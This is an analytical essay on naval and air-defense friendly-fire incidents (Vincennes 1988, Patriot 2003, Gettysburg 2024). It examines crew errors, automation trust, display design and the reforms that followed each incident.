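### How the attack on USS Stark shifted the burden of doubt

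The force's orders required crews to label every track originating in Iran, including airliners, "unknown assumed enemy." Those orders reflected a year of growing danger in the Gulf, which began for the Navy with the Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark in May 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*, a board of inquiry found the inaction of Stark's captain unacceptable, and the Navy forced him out.

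The Navy then revised its rules of engagement. Commanders still had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. The revision stressed that commanders did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships.

A notice to airmen that September put more of the burden of identification on pilots. It warned that aircraft could be at risk if they did not identify themselves when asked (Los Angeles Times, 1988). An airliner's silence could now count as a sign of hostile intent, even if its pilot never heard the request.

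Older guidance, from 1986, made it even harder for an aircraft to appear harmless. It named suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that the attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment, so crews could not clear an aircraft just because it was behaving normally. Fogarty thought crews would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but controllers had assigned Flight 655 only 14,000 feet for its short trip across the Gulf.

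Recent events also gave reason for suspicion. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. On three of the previous four days, Iranian F-14 patrols had begun at about 10:30, close to the Airbus's takeoff time. In April, Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in the same area without answering IFF queries. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise".

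Several of the clues on Rogers's list would have looked the same for an airliner. Vincennes was a mile from the center of the airway, so almost any airliner on that route would have flown nearly straight at it. An airliner would not have noticed the cruiser's fire-control radar locking on, because airliners carry no equipment to detect it. The ship's sensors detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, but they were unlikely to pick up an Airbus's weather radar at that angle.

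#### How much weight could one reply bear?

A Mode II code that really came from the aircraft would have ruled out an airliner. The code's value as evidence therefore depended on how often a stray reply appears beside the wrong aircraft. The timetable for July 3 shows civil departures from Bandar Abbas at six different times, and recent military patrols had averaged roughly three a day. On those figures alone, about one departing flight in three was military. The gunfight made a military flight more likely, so a one-in-two chance is also a reasonable estimate.

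Let f be the probability that the aircraft was a fighter before the code appeared. Suppose that a fighter shows Mode II 80% of the time and that a stray Mode II reply appears beside an airliner with probability e. Once the code has appeared, the probability of a fighter is:

0.8f ÷ (0.8f + e(1 − f))

| Chance of a stray military reply (e) | Starting from one in three | Starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
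| 1 in 100 | 98% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 89% |
| 1 in 4 | 62% | 76% |

The 80% figure and the values of e are invented, and the crew had no such figures. But by the rough calculation based on the deaths on Stark, a captain would need to be about 89% sure of an attack before firing at what might be an airliner with 290 people aboard. A military code might not justify that much confidence, because the console's range gate could be miles from the target. Even if the aircraft was an F-14, it might not have attacked. American ships had challenged seven F-14s in recent weeks, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February.

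### Did the crew's errors decide the outcome?

The three senior officers who assessed the evidence disagreed about how much the crew's mistaken reports mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's information. Crist thought that the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought that neither the identification code nor the reported descent had been critical, because an unknown aircraft that was assumed hostile, ignored warnings and kept approaching would have been treated the same way as an F-14.

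The sequence of events partly supports Crowe. At 10:21, Rogers's team announced that they intended to fire, more than two minutes before he received the first report that the aircraft was descending. That report came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, and he testified that it was one piece of information among many.

Crowe's argument is weaker on the F-14 label. The commander in Bahrain could not check the identification, yet he gave it as one of his reasons for approving the engagement. The crew's warnings also changed after the label appeared, from hailing an unidentified aircraft to hailing an "Iranian F-14" on the military frequency. If the commander had heard that the aircraft was unidentified, climbing, and answering in a transponder mode that airliners use, he would have had more reason to ask questions.

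Rogers had also let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing, which suggests that he was not yet sure. If so, the mistaken report that it was descending reached him when it could most affect his decision. Nobody can show that a correct report would have stopped him, but it would have removed one of the two strongest reasons to think the aircraft was attacking.

### Four explanations

#### Stress and scenario fulfillment

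Fogarty was puzzled that the testimony differed so much from the tapes, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had ended. From their analysis, he suggested that stress and fixation on one task had played a major role. After hearing the Mode II report, the tactical information coordinator became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, and he seems to have unconsciously distorted later information to fit an attack. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment."

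The errors support this idea because the important ones made the aircraft seem faster, lower or more military, whereas random misreadings should sometimes have made it seem less threatening. The idea also explains why a second IFF query without a Mode II reply changed nothing. But it describes the pattern of errors better than it explains their cause. One officer, under the same stress in the same room, noticed the aircraft slowly rising and told Rogers it might be commercial.

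Rochlin, who studied large technical organizations at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that stress is normal in combat. If a warship's captain gets good information only when the crew is calm, stress alone cannot explain the problem.

#### Display design

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators. But a system can work as designed and still be hard to use. Fogarty also recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and look for a way to make the range gate follow the hooked track. After seeing a reconstruction, Crowe wanted a display that showed whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

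Ding (2024) generalizes this criticism in *Machine Failing*. He argues that the military lets users comment on software mainly at the end of the buying process, when it is too late to change the basic design, and that this set the crews of Vincennes and of the Patriot batteries up to fail. He thinks investigators who find that software performed flawlessly define failure too narrowly.

The range gate is the best evidence for blaming the system's design, because a gate that followed the aircraft would probably have prevented the false code. Altitude is weaker evidence, because the correct number was on the console in front of Rogers's chief air defense adviser, and Crist criticized the adviser for not looking at it. A better display might have made it obvious that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew could have found this out from the displays they had.

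#### An aggressive captain

In 1989, Commander David Carlson, who had commanded USS Sides, publicly blamed the shootdown on Rogers's aggressiveness. The surface fight partly supports this. Rogers chased small boats at high speed and into Iranian waters in a cruiser built for air defense. In its case at the International Court of Justice, Iran stressed that the Airbus was in Iranian airspace. If Vincennes had stayed farther south, its crew would have had more time to assess the aircraft, and there would probably have been no gunfight to distract Rogers.

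The charge that Rogers was aggressive fits his handling of the aircraft less well. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until it was much closer, even though his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles. Fogarty took the delay as a sign that Rogers understood the seriousness of the decision. Rogers's aggressiveness may help explain why the ship was in that position, but it does not explain why his crew told him that a climbing aircraft was descending.

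#### Organization

Navy tradition holds the captain responsible for everything that happens on the ship, so the inquiry asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably given his understanding of the situation. Rochlin thought it should have asked how that understanding had become so wrong.

His answer depends on the difference between controlling events and managing them. An organization that tries to control events uses a model of what can happen, compares incoming information with it and corrects any deviation. One that manages events accepts that it cannot know everything and adjusts as it goes, like an outfielder running to catch a fly ball. Control works well when the model covers the situation. Aegis was designed, and its crews were trained, for large air battles in the open ocean, where an aircraft flying straight at the ship was probably an attacker. That model fit poorly in a narrow strait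 crossed by airliners.

Fogarty's findings support much of this. He wrote that the Navy had designed its methods for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. In a large exercise on the way to the Gulf, the crew of Vincennes had distinguished attackers from friendly aircraft mainly by Mode 4, which airliners do not use. They had also missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because the Navy sent the ship early.

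The organization of the combat information center mattered even more. Rogers had made his best air defense officer the coordinator for the whole force and relied on him for the air picture, but that officer also had to talk to the commander in Bahrain by radio. Another officer, who had learned the role only on the job, coordinated the ship's own air defense. Crist concluded that this arrangement removed a double check. Fogarty thought that the tactical information coordinator saw the replacement as an inexperienced, weak leader and so took on a leading role himself.

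The team was large and gathered several kinds of evidence, but it had in effect come to depend on one man calling out over a circuit. So many people had joined that circuit that it degraded, and the crew had to keep switching to another.

Rochlin's comparison with USS Sides is less convincing. He says that Sides, with simpler technology, classified the aircraft correctly "in precisely the same circumstances", but Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was going to pass it at a distance. Some of the Sides crew did recognize a commercial flight, though the officer in charge of their watch did not recall hearing this, and nobody told Vincennes. An officer on Sides dismissed the aircraft as a threat partly because it would pass at a distance and partly because an F-14 had little ability to attack ships, so he may not have recognized it as an airliner.

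The organizational explanation accounts for the most evidence because it explains both the first mistake and the failure to catch it. It is also the hardest to test, because almost any accident reveals some flaw in how people divided the work. None of these findings led to punishment. Crist issued one officer a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody in the Navy would face discipline.

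### Was it under-trust?

Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case in which people trained to be skeptical of a system failed to interpret it correctly or trust it appropriately. The crew relied on the recorded altitude less than its accuracy warranted, which counts as under-trust by the definition used here. But the published findings contain no sign that anyone doubted or overruled the radar. The people who could have checked the altitude either did not look at it or misread it.

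The senior officers trusted one another too much. Rogers did not normally take information directly from console operators, and he had great confidence in his air defense adviser. The adviser accepted the reports of a descent because he knew the men who made them. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Teaching this crew to be more skeptical of automation would not have helped, and might have made them even less likely to check the display.

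With the IFF code, the crew made the opposite mistake and trusted a machine too much. They accepted one reading from a console that could attach a reply to the wrong aircraft, and they kept believing it after another query failed to repeat it. The tactical information coordinator's error comes close to the strict definition of automation bias, because he had seen the contrary evidence himself and had more than three minutes before the launch. But both results came from a machine, and he kept the one that fit the attack he expected, so deference to a machine does not fully explain his error.

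## What did each service change after its accidents?

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy spent about nine years studying how crews make decisions and tested new displays and training on its own officers. After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own judgment, and the Army changed the system's software, its firing chain and some of its training. The Navy measured the effect of its new displays in a controlled test, but there is little public evidence that it used them at sea. The Army put more of its changes into service, but testers kept finding crews who were not ready for difficult engagements.

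### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

The Office of Naval Research paid for the Navy's program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (James McCarthy, Joan Johnston and Carol Paris, 1998) traces the program to the incidents involving Vincennes and USS Stark. The Vincennes crew fired on an airliner, while the Stark crew failed to stop an attacking jet. Teaching crews to hold fire longer might have saved the airliner, but it would have made another Stark more likely. The researchers therefore had to help officers understand a contact better, whether or not they then decided to fire.

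Navy researchers began by analyzing how captains and tactical action officers work. In 87% of the exchanges these officers used to size up a situation, they matched what they saw to something they had met before, according to Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. In another 12%, they built a story to explain events that fit no familiar pattern. Matching is fast and usually works, but it can fail badly when an airliner resembles an attacking fighter.

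The researchers then put experienced teams through simulated missions with the Navy's existing displays. The teams made several of the mistakes that investigators had found or suspected on Vincennes. They mixed up track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first judgment of a threat throughout a scenario, regardless of new information. Morrison and colleagues do not say how often each error occurred, but the fact that other teams made them is good evidence that the Vincennes crew was not unusually careless.

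#### A display that lists the evidence against a threat

The TADMUS team built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer. They designed it to leave as many decisions as possible to the officers and to present the ship's existing data in a more usable form. The last column of the table matches each part of the display to a problem from the Vincennes inquiry, and these matches are interpretive.

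| Part of the display | What it showed | Related problem on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Track profile | A plot of the aircraft's altitude and distance over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Officers had to remember one altitude and compare it with a later one |
| Track summary | Speed, altitude, IFF replies and radar emissions, with an arrow for climbing, level or descending | A sailor reported a descent while the aircraft climbed |
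| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current assessment, missing information, and assumptions | The crew kept the F-14 label after another query failed to repeat the military code |
| Response manager | Planned actions, the best time for each, and which ones the crew had taken | The captain was directing a gunfight at the same time |
| Priority list | The most pressing tracks in order, with new alerts | The captain learned of the aircraft late |

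The "basis for assessment" panel was the part most directly aimed at countering automation bias and people's attachment to their first guess. For Flight 655, it might have listed the approach toward the ship and the unanswered warnings as evidence of a threat, and the steady climb as evidence against one. It would also have listed the assumptions an officer had to make to accept the assessment, such as that the aircraft carried a weapon. The officer could then try to check that assumption, for instance by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

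An arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending was a much simpler idea. Admiral Crowe had asked for a display with this information in 1988, but in 1996 Morrison and colleagues wrote that officers using conventional systems still had to work it out for themselves.

#### The test on eight teams

Eight expert teams tried an early version of the display in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with the display and two without it, in varied order so that practice would not favor either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts and little time. In the table, "significantly" means that a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the display had no effect.

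| What the researchers measured | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through a scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late in a scenario | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
| Warning contacts or illuminating them with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
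| Officers' rating of its usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |

The officers also had less need to clarify an aircraft's speed, altitude or identity aloud. On Vincennes, the false report that the airliner was descending had spread by voice over a crowded circuit, among people who could have read the altitude themselves.

These results are encouraging for a small study, but they bear more on Stark than on Vincennes, because the teams noticed dangerous contacts sooner and defended themselves in time more often. The published results do not include the number of airliners or friendly aircraft that teams wrongly engaged, so the claim that the display would prevent such shootdowns rests on the officers' opinion of it. The officers looked most often at the panels for quick reading and less at the one that listed contrary evidence, although they said it helped when data conflicted and they had time. The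 researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so nobody knows which panels produced the gains.

#### Teaching a team to correct itself

The program's other main product was training that teaches a team to find its own mistakes. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a version that takes about five and a half hours. Each student spends two and a half hours on computer lessons in decision-making, then half an hour learning to recognize good and bad teamwork. The team spends the remaining time on two practice scenarios.

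Before each scenario, the team holds a short briefing. Observers note examples of how members pass information, back one another up, take the initiative and communicate. Afterward, an instructor replays the scenario on the new display, pausing at the hardest decisions, and leads the team through what went well and badly. The second time, the student acting as captain leads the discussion. Members have to recall specific instances and agree on what to change. A team that did this regularly might notice, for example, that everyone had relied on one man's altitude reports.

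Johnston and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which TADMUS training improved performance under stress, but they give no figures. They were also running a final experiment to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. When they wrote, half the teams had finished and the analysis was still under way, so they reported no results.

The design also had limits. The participants were students at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers rather than crews who served together. No group received the training without the display, so it would be hard to attribute any improvement to the training. Raters had struggled to agree on how well a team performed, so the researchers had to redesign their scoring method.

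#### What reached the fleet

The clearest evidence of practical use comes from training, where the Navy refined the self-correction method in a separate program to support instructors aboard ships. McCarthy and colleagues designed a self-paced trainer when budget cuts, smaller crews and more overseas operations were moving training from schools to ships.

It is less clear what happened to the display. In 1999, Johnston and colleagues expected parts of it to go into the Multi-Modal Watchstation, an experimental console meant to let fewer sailors run air defense. This was an odd use for research that began with a crew's failure to check one another's reports. A better display might let a smaller team do the same work, but fewer people would be there to catch a mistake. These papers describe a prototype and plans to transfer it, but they do not establish that the Navy installed the display across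 the fleet or required every crew to take the training.

### The Air Force takes over the decision to fire

The most drastic change to Patriot came during the 2003 war. After the F/A-18C shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defense, according to Hawley. Crews could therefore no longer fire on their own authority at an aircraft the system had mislabeled as a missile, as one crew had at the Tornado.

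The rule left little chance of stopping a ballistic missile in time, but Iraq launched no more of them, and Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. The absence of further shootdowns is therefore almost no evidence of whether the rule worked.

Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. The current rules are not public, but commanders have probably delegated the authority to fire at ballistic missiles or granted it in advance. Coalition forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). That would be hard to do if someone outside the battery had to approve every shot separately.

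### What the Army changed in the system and its crews

In October 2004, the Army Research Laboratory briefed General Vane, who had asked for its assessment. It recommended that the Army rethink what Patriot automates and who commands whom, so that soldiers rather than software make firing decisions. It also recommended building more expert crews. A month later, the Defense Science Board made similar recommendations and added that crews should train on confusing scenarios with surprises.

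| Recommendation | What the Army did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Give soldiers effective control over engagements | Added oversight to the firing chain; tried out a larger command post | The automatic mode still gave operators few points at which to intervene |
| Build more expert crews | Taught trainees to query the system's classifications | Training was not much longer, and soldiers still left air battle jobs too soon |
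| Train on confusing scenarios with surprises | Added incidents like those of 2003 to training | Similar errors recurred when tests departed from the script |

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that Patriot is not always right. Trainees now learn to query the system to confirm or reject a label. A crew with that habit might have opened the page of speed data that nobody checked before the F/A-18C shootdown. But a query helps only if the system holds better evidence than the label, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had little such evidence.

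#### A command post modeled on Aegis

The Army also wrote new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to fix many of the faults that had appeared in the war. A proposal to add a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post came with it. Hawley compares this center to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, the center would decide when to fire, instead of the two people in a battery's control station. The designers had to show that the larger team would understand the air battle better and still decide in time.

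Soldiers prepared for the trial from the fall of 2005 through the summer of 2006. Hawley's team, which was evaluating how people performed, saw them complete training events without reaching the required standard. In the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". Because the crews were poorly prepared, the results could not show whether the center itself was a good idea. It is also unclear whether the oversight that the Army later added to the firing chain came from this design.

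Hawley's team had a stake in finding that training was poor, because it had recommended better training. But Hawley reports that the Army Evaluation Center also concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software still mostly did not address these problems.

#### Checking Hawley's judgment

In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened training for individuals or units, had mostly added new material to old courses, and still moved operators on too soon.

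The Pentagon's test office, which does not answer to the Army, supports him for the years up to 2013. In a test that ran from May 2012 to January 2013, the office found that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements" (*Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, 2013). It said the same had been true in the user tests of two earlier software versions. Many of the test unit's experienced operators had also transferred to units about to deploy, and those who remained varied widely in skill as a result.

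Because of those transfers, deployed crews were probably better than the test unit, so the test may have understated how well Patriot would do in a war. But the transfers also show the instability Hawley describes, in which units lose people about as soon as they become good at the job.

Some of the test office's recommendations remained unfinished. In 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* recommended more simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, and asked the Army to test Patriot in large exercises with many types of aircraft and other nations' forces. Eight years later, the office was still asking for those exercises. It also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon that Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for, so that the Army could check its computer models against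 a real missile.

Software upgrades did not reliably solve the problem either. The version in the 2012 test performed better than the previous one against some threats and worse against others, so a crew that had learned when to trust the old version would have had to relearn this for the new one.

### Patriot units in 2025 and 2026

The Army's more recent public statements are about how few Patriot units it has. In July 2025, General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, called Patriot "our most stressed force element". Trevithick (2025), in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, reports that the Army had 15 battalions, 14 of them available, and that one battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. In the remarks Trevithick quotes, Mingus discussed battalions, radars and missiles but not training time or crew turnover, so the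 remarks are not evidence for or against Hawley's claims.

Crews on long deployments spend many hours at the console, but they may spend most of that time watching quiet screens, and they have less time for difficult practice. The Army plans to address this by adding four battalions, including one for Guam, but that could make experience scarcer at first. If the Army spread today's experienced operators evenly across 19 battalions instead of 15, each battalion would have about a fifth fewer of them until new soldiers caught up.

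#### The new command system

The Army is also introducing the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that connects radars and launchers, along with a new radar that covers every direction. Mingus expected the two together to make 15 battalions as useful as 30, because the Army could split batteries into smaller groups and spread them out.

For crews, the more important benefit may be a better air picture, which the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked. A crew that can see data from several radars is more likely to notice when its own radar is wrong. In 2007, Hawley listed an integrated command system among the expected improvements, so the Army has been slow to deliver it.

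A shared picture can also spread a mistake, such as the false missile track before the F/A-18C shootdown. IBCS will reduce that risk only if operators can tell whether two reports come from separate sensors or repeat one sensor's error. Mingus's claims are expectations about coverage and numbers, not test results about how crews use the system.

#### The Iran war

The Iran war that began in 2026 has put far more pressure on Patriot crews than the 2003 invasion of Iraq did. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* (2026) calls it the largest air and missile defense fight in American history. *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the United States had used about two-thirds of its prewar Patriot interceptors by late July. A shortage gives commanders a reason besides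 safety to want a track checked before a crew fires at it.

As of early December 2026, no one had published findings on how well Patriot crews had classified tracks or questioned the system in this war. The Army investigated a drone strike in Kuwait that killed six soldiers, but its nearly 400-page report is heavily redacted, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026).

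Friendly fire has brought down American jets in the war, but the suspected shooters identified so far are other aircraft. People familiar with the loss of three F-15Es on March 2 blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, though an investigation was still open. Central Command said another American aircraft had mistakenly targeted the F-16 lost on December 4, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

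Investigators could not judge the crews by the share of mistaken engagements alone, even if it fell to zero. In the 2012 and 2013 flight tests, crews usually planned two interceptors for each ballistic missile. At that rate, 1,700 interceptors would mean roughly 850 engagements. If none of them had hit a friendly aircraft, the 95% confidence interval for the share of mistaken engagements would run from zero to about 0.4%, compared with 2% to 52% for the 11 engagements in 2003. But the share would fall simply because crews had many more real missiles to shoot at. To judge the crews, investigators would need to know how often friendly aircraft were labeled hostile and what the crews did next.

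### Changing authority, displays or people

Taking away a crew's authority to fire is the fastest remedy, because a commander can do it with one order and no new equipment. It works only if the person who gets the authority knows more than the crew. In 1988, the commander in Bahrain knew no more about the aircraft than Captain Rogers did. In 2003, an Air Force controller who knew where coalition aircraft were flying would have been better placed to decide, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had poor communications and little time to ask anyone. The system's settings also have to enforce the rule, because an order alone does not restrain the software, as the F/A-18C shootdown showed.

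A better display still helps when crew members change jobs. The officers in the TADMUS test benefited from theirs after very little practice, and even a newcomer can read an upward arrow. Still, displays can show only what the sensors have collected. The arrow would have contradicted the report that Flight 655 was descending, but it would not have revealed that the military code was stray. A list of evidence could not have supplied the Tornado's missing transponder reply, though it might have shown the crew how much the missile label depended on the lack of a reply.

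Training can address the widest range of faults, because a skilled crew can sometimes handle one that no designer foresaw. One Patriot battery did so in 2003, when its officers held fire on the second F/A-18 and studied its flight data. But the Army has to rebuild a crew's judgment every time it moves people, whereas it can keep a restriction or a software change in place for years with little further effort. The test unit, for example, lost many of its best operators just before the Pentagon assessed its crews.

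## What does the 2024 USS Gettysburg shootdown say about the Navy's approach?

The Navy's changes after the Vincennes shootdown did not stop the crew of another Aegis cruiser from firing on the wrong aircraft. Early on December 22, 2024, the crew of USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at U.S. Navy F/A-18 fighters that were about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there for about a year. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two aviators ejected, and the second narrowly missed another jet. All four aviators survived.

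Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernization, which included major upgrades to its air defenses, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

The Navy released its heavily redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. The official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier's group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary does not mention the equipment, although the investigators found serious faults in it.

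### The night of December 21

Truman and its escorts entered the Red Sea on December 14, and Gettysburg followed four days later. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was in charge of defending the whole group against aircraft and missiles. On December 21 the group launched its first strikes on Yemen.

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) gives the most detailed public chronology. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, worked from the redacted report. He gets the report's release date wrong, so his details deserve some caution, but most of them fit the passages that journalists have quoted. The table combines his chronology with the account in Air Force Times and uses Greenwich time, which is three hours behind local time in the Red Sea.

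| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49–17:11 | Fighters assigned to defend the group take off, followed by an E-2D radar plane |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16, the data link it shares with other ships and aircraft |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 18:21 | The E-2D crew report three possible cruise missiles |
| 20:03 | The strike crews report releasing their weapons; the E-2D crew track eight more threats |
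| Shortly after 21:00 | Link 16 comes back |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands; some defending fighters, their tankers and the E-2D are still flying |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg crew detect two approaching tracks |
| 23:24–23:26 | The crew fire at the first track, and about 40 seconds later at the second |
| About 23:30 | The carrier's battle watch captain has still given no order to stop |

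The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the group, which surprised Hodges enough that he called his superiors. A U.S. official told The War Zone that the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones that night (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*).

The first jet that Gettysburg hit had been refueling other fighters. It was flying at 300 knots and descending through 2,000 feet, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The crew saw the missile launch and assumed it was meant for a drone, until the missile turned toward them.

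The crew of the second jet, five miles behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot lit the afterburners. The aviators said the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them before exploding in the water. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* says instead that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. Both accounts can be true if the ship's crew cut off the missile's guidance and it coasted past. Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into this possibility within days.

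At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact the display had earlier shown as a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer on the carrier who supervises the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

An order would have had to come within about 40 seconds to prevent the second launch, so most of that five-minute delay had no effect on it. The investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped that shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The rest of the delay mattered more for a third friendly aircraft, whose safety depended during those minutes on the crew that had just fired at two others. The Gettysburg crew tracked this aircraft too but did not fire on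 it.

### How friendly jets came to look like missiles

An Aegis crew normally has several ways to recognize a friendly aircraft. On this night almost all of them were degraded at once.

| Source of identity | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4 | An encrypted reply from each friendly jet | Old replies stayed on the screen, and new ones were missing or did not match up with other track data |
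| Link 16 | Each aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Repeated outages for weeks, three hours of outage that evening, and a separate fault in handling position reports |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Radar data pooled from ships and aircraft | Known problems since the start of the deployment |
| The ship's SPY-1 radar | An unbroken track from the jet's patrol station to the carrier | The crew had reduced coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land |
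| The E-2D | A second radar picture, from above | Its radar malfunctioned |
| The flight plan | Which aircraft were due back, and when | The cruiser's crew did not understand it |

The reduced radar coverage probably did more harm than its short duration suggests. Cruiser crews turn off part of the radar during helicopter operations because the beam could injure people or damage the helicopter. If they lose track of a returning jet during that time, they also lose its history, including where it came from and whether it answered an earlier query. When the radar picks the jet up again, it appears as a new track close to the ship and heading toward the group, just as a low-flying missile would when first detected.

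Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes this sequence in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He says one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar went down, and another labeled the jet a missile when it reappeared. Eyer wrote in early 2025, months before the report came out, and relied on unnamed sources.

The jets were not flying much like missiles. Anti-ship cruise missiles usually approach much lower than 2,000 feet, and most are faster than 300 knots. The investigators also wrote that "multiple data points" should have indicated that the aircraft were friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025).

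#### Two false beliefs

The investigators attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The strike aircraft had been back for an hour and a half, but the jets that had been defending them were still in the air.

Each belief made the other harder to correct. Suppose that h is the probability that a track is hostile before the ship queries it, and that m is the chance that faulty IFF fails to show a friendly jet's reply. A missile never replies. If the crew see no reply, the probability that the track is hostile is:

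h ÷ (h + m(1 − h))

| What the crew believe about the traffic | IFF misses 1 friendly reply in 100 | IFF misses 1 friendly reply in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all friendly jets have landed (h = 90%) | 99.9% | 95% |
| Several friendly jets are still due (h = 10%) | 92% | 18% |

The inputs are invented, but with them, a crew that corrected only one of the beliefs would still be more than 90% sure that it faced a missile. It would have a strong reason to doubt this only if it knew both that jets were still in the air and that the IFF was failing.

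Even 18% is above the rough 5% threshold for shooting at what might be a two-seat jet, so it could justify firing if the crew had no way to check. But the carrier's controllers were already talking to the lead jet, so this crew could check.

### Why the watch did not know that IFF was failing

Gettysburg's crew already knew about the IFF faults. According to Shukla, the watch officer's logbook showed an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown, on equipment that should have had none. There were five more failures and resets in the final five hours before the shootdown. If these were counted the same way as the failures in the log, IFF was failing at more than twice the week's average rate.

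The sailors did not report those five failures to the strike group, though its standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF. So the group's commanders had no reason that night to take extra care over the cruiser's identifications. But they did have earlier warnings, because soon after the deployment began, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the cruiser share tracks and identities with other units, according to Business Insider.

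Knowledge of the IFF malfunction was lost when the watch changed on the ship. A new team took over in the combat information center as the jets were returning, and it saw unknown contacts where a working system would have shown friendly ones. An intermittent fault is especially easy to overlook at a change of watch, because a set that has just been reset appears to be working.

The crew may also have learned the wrong lesson from repeated resets. A sailor who restarts a system eleven times a day without consequences can come to see its failures as a nuisance rather than a reason to doubt the labels on the screen. This is a guess about the crew's state of mind, but it would explain how they could log so many failures and still expect the equipment to work.

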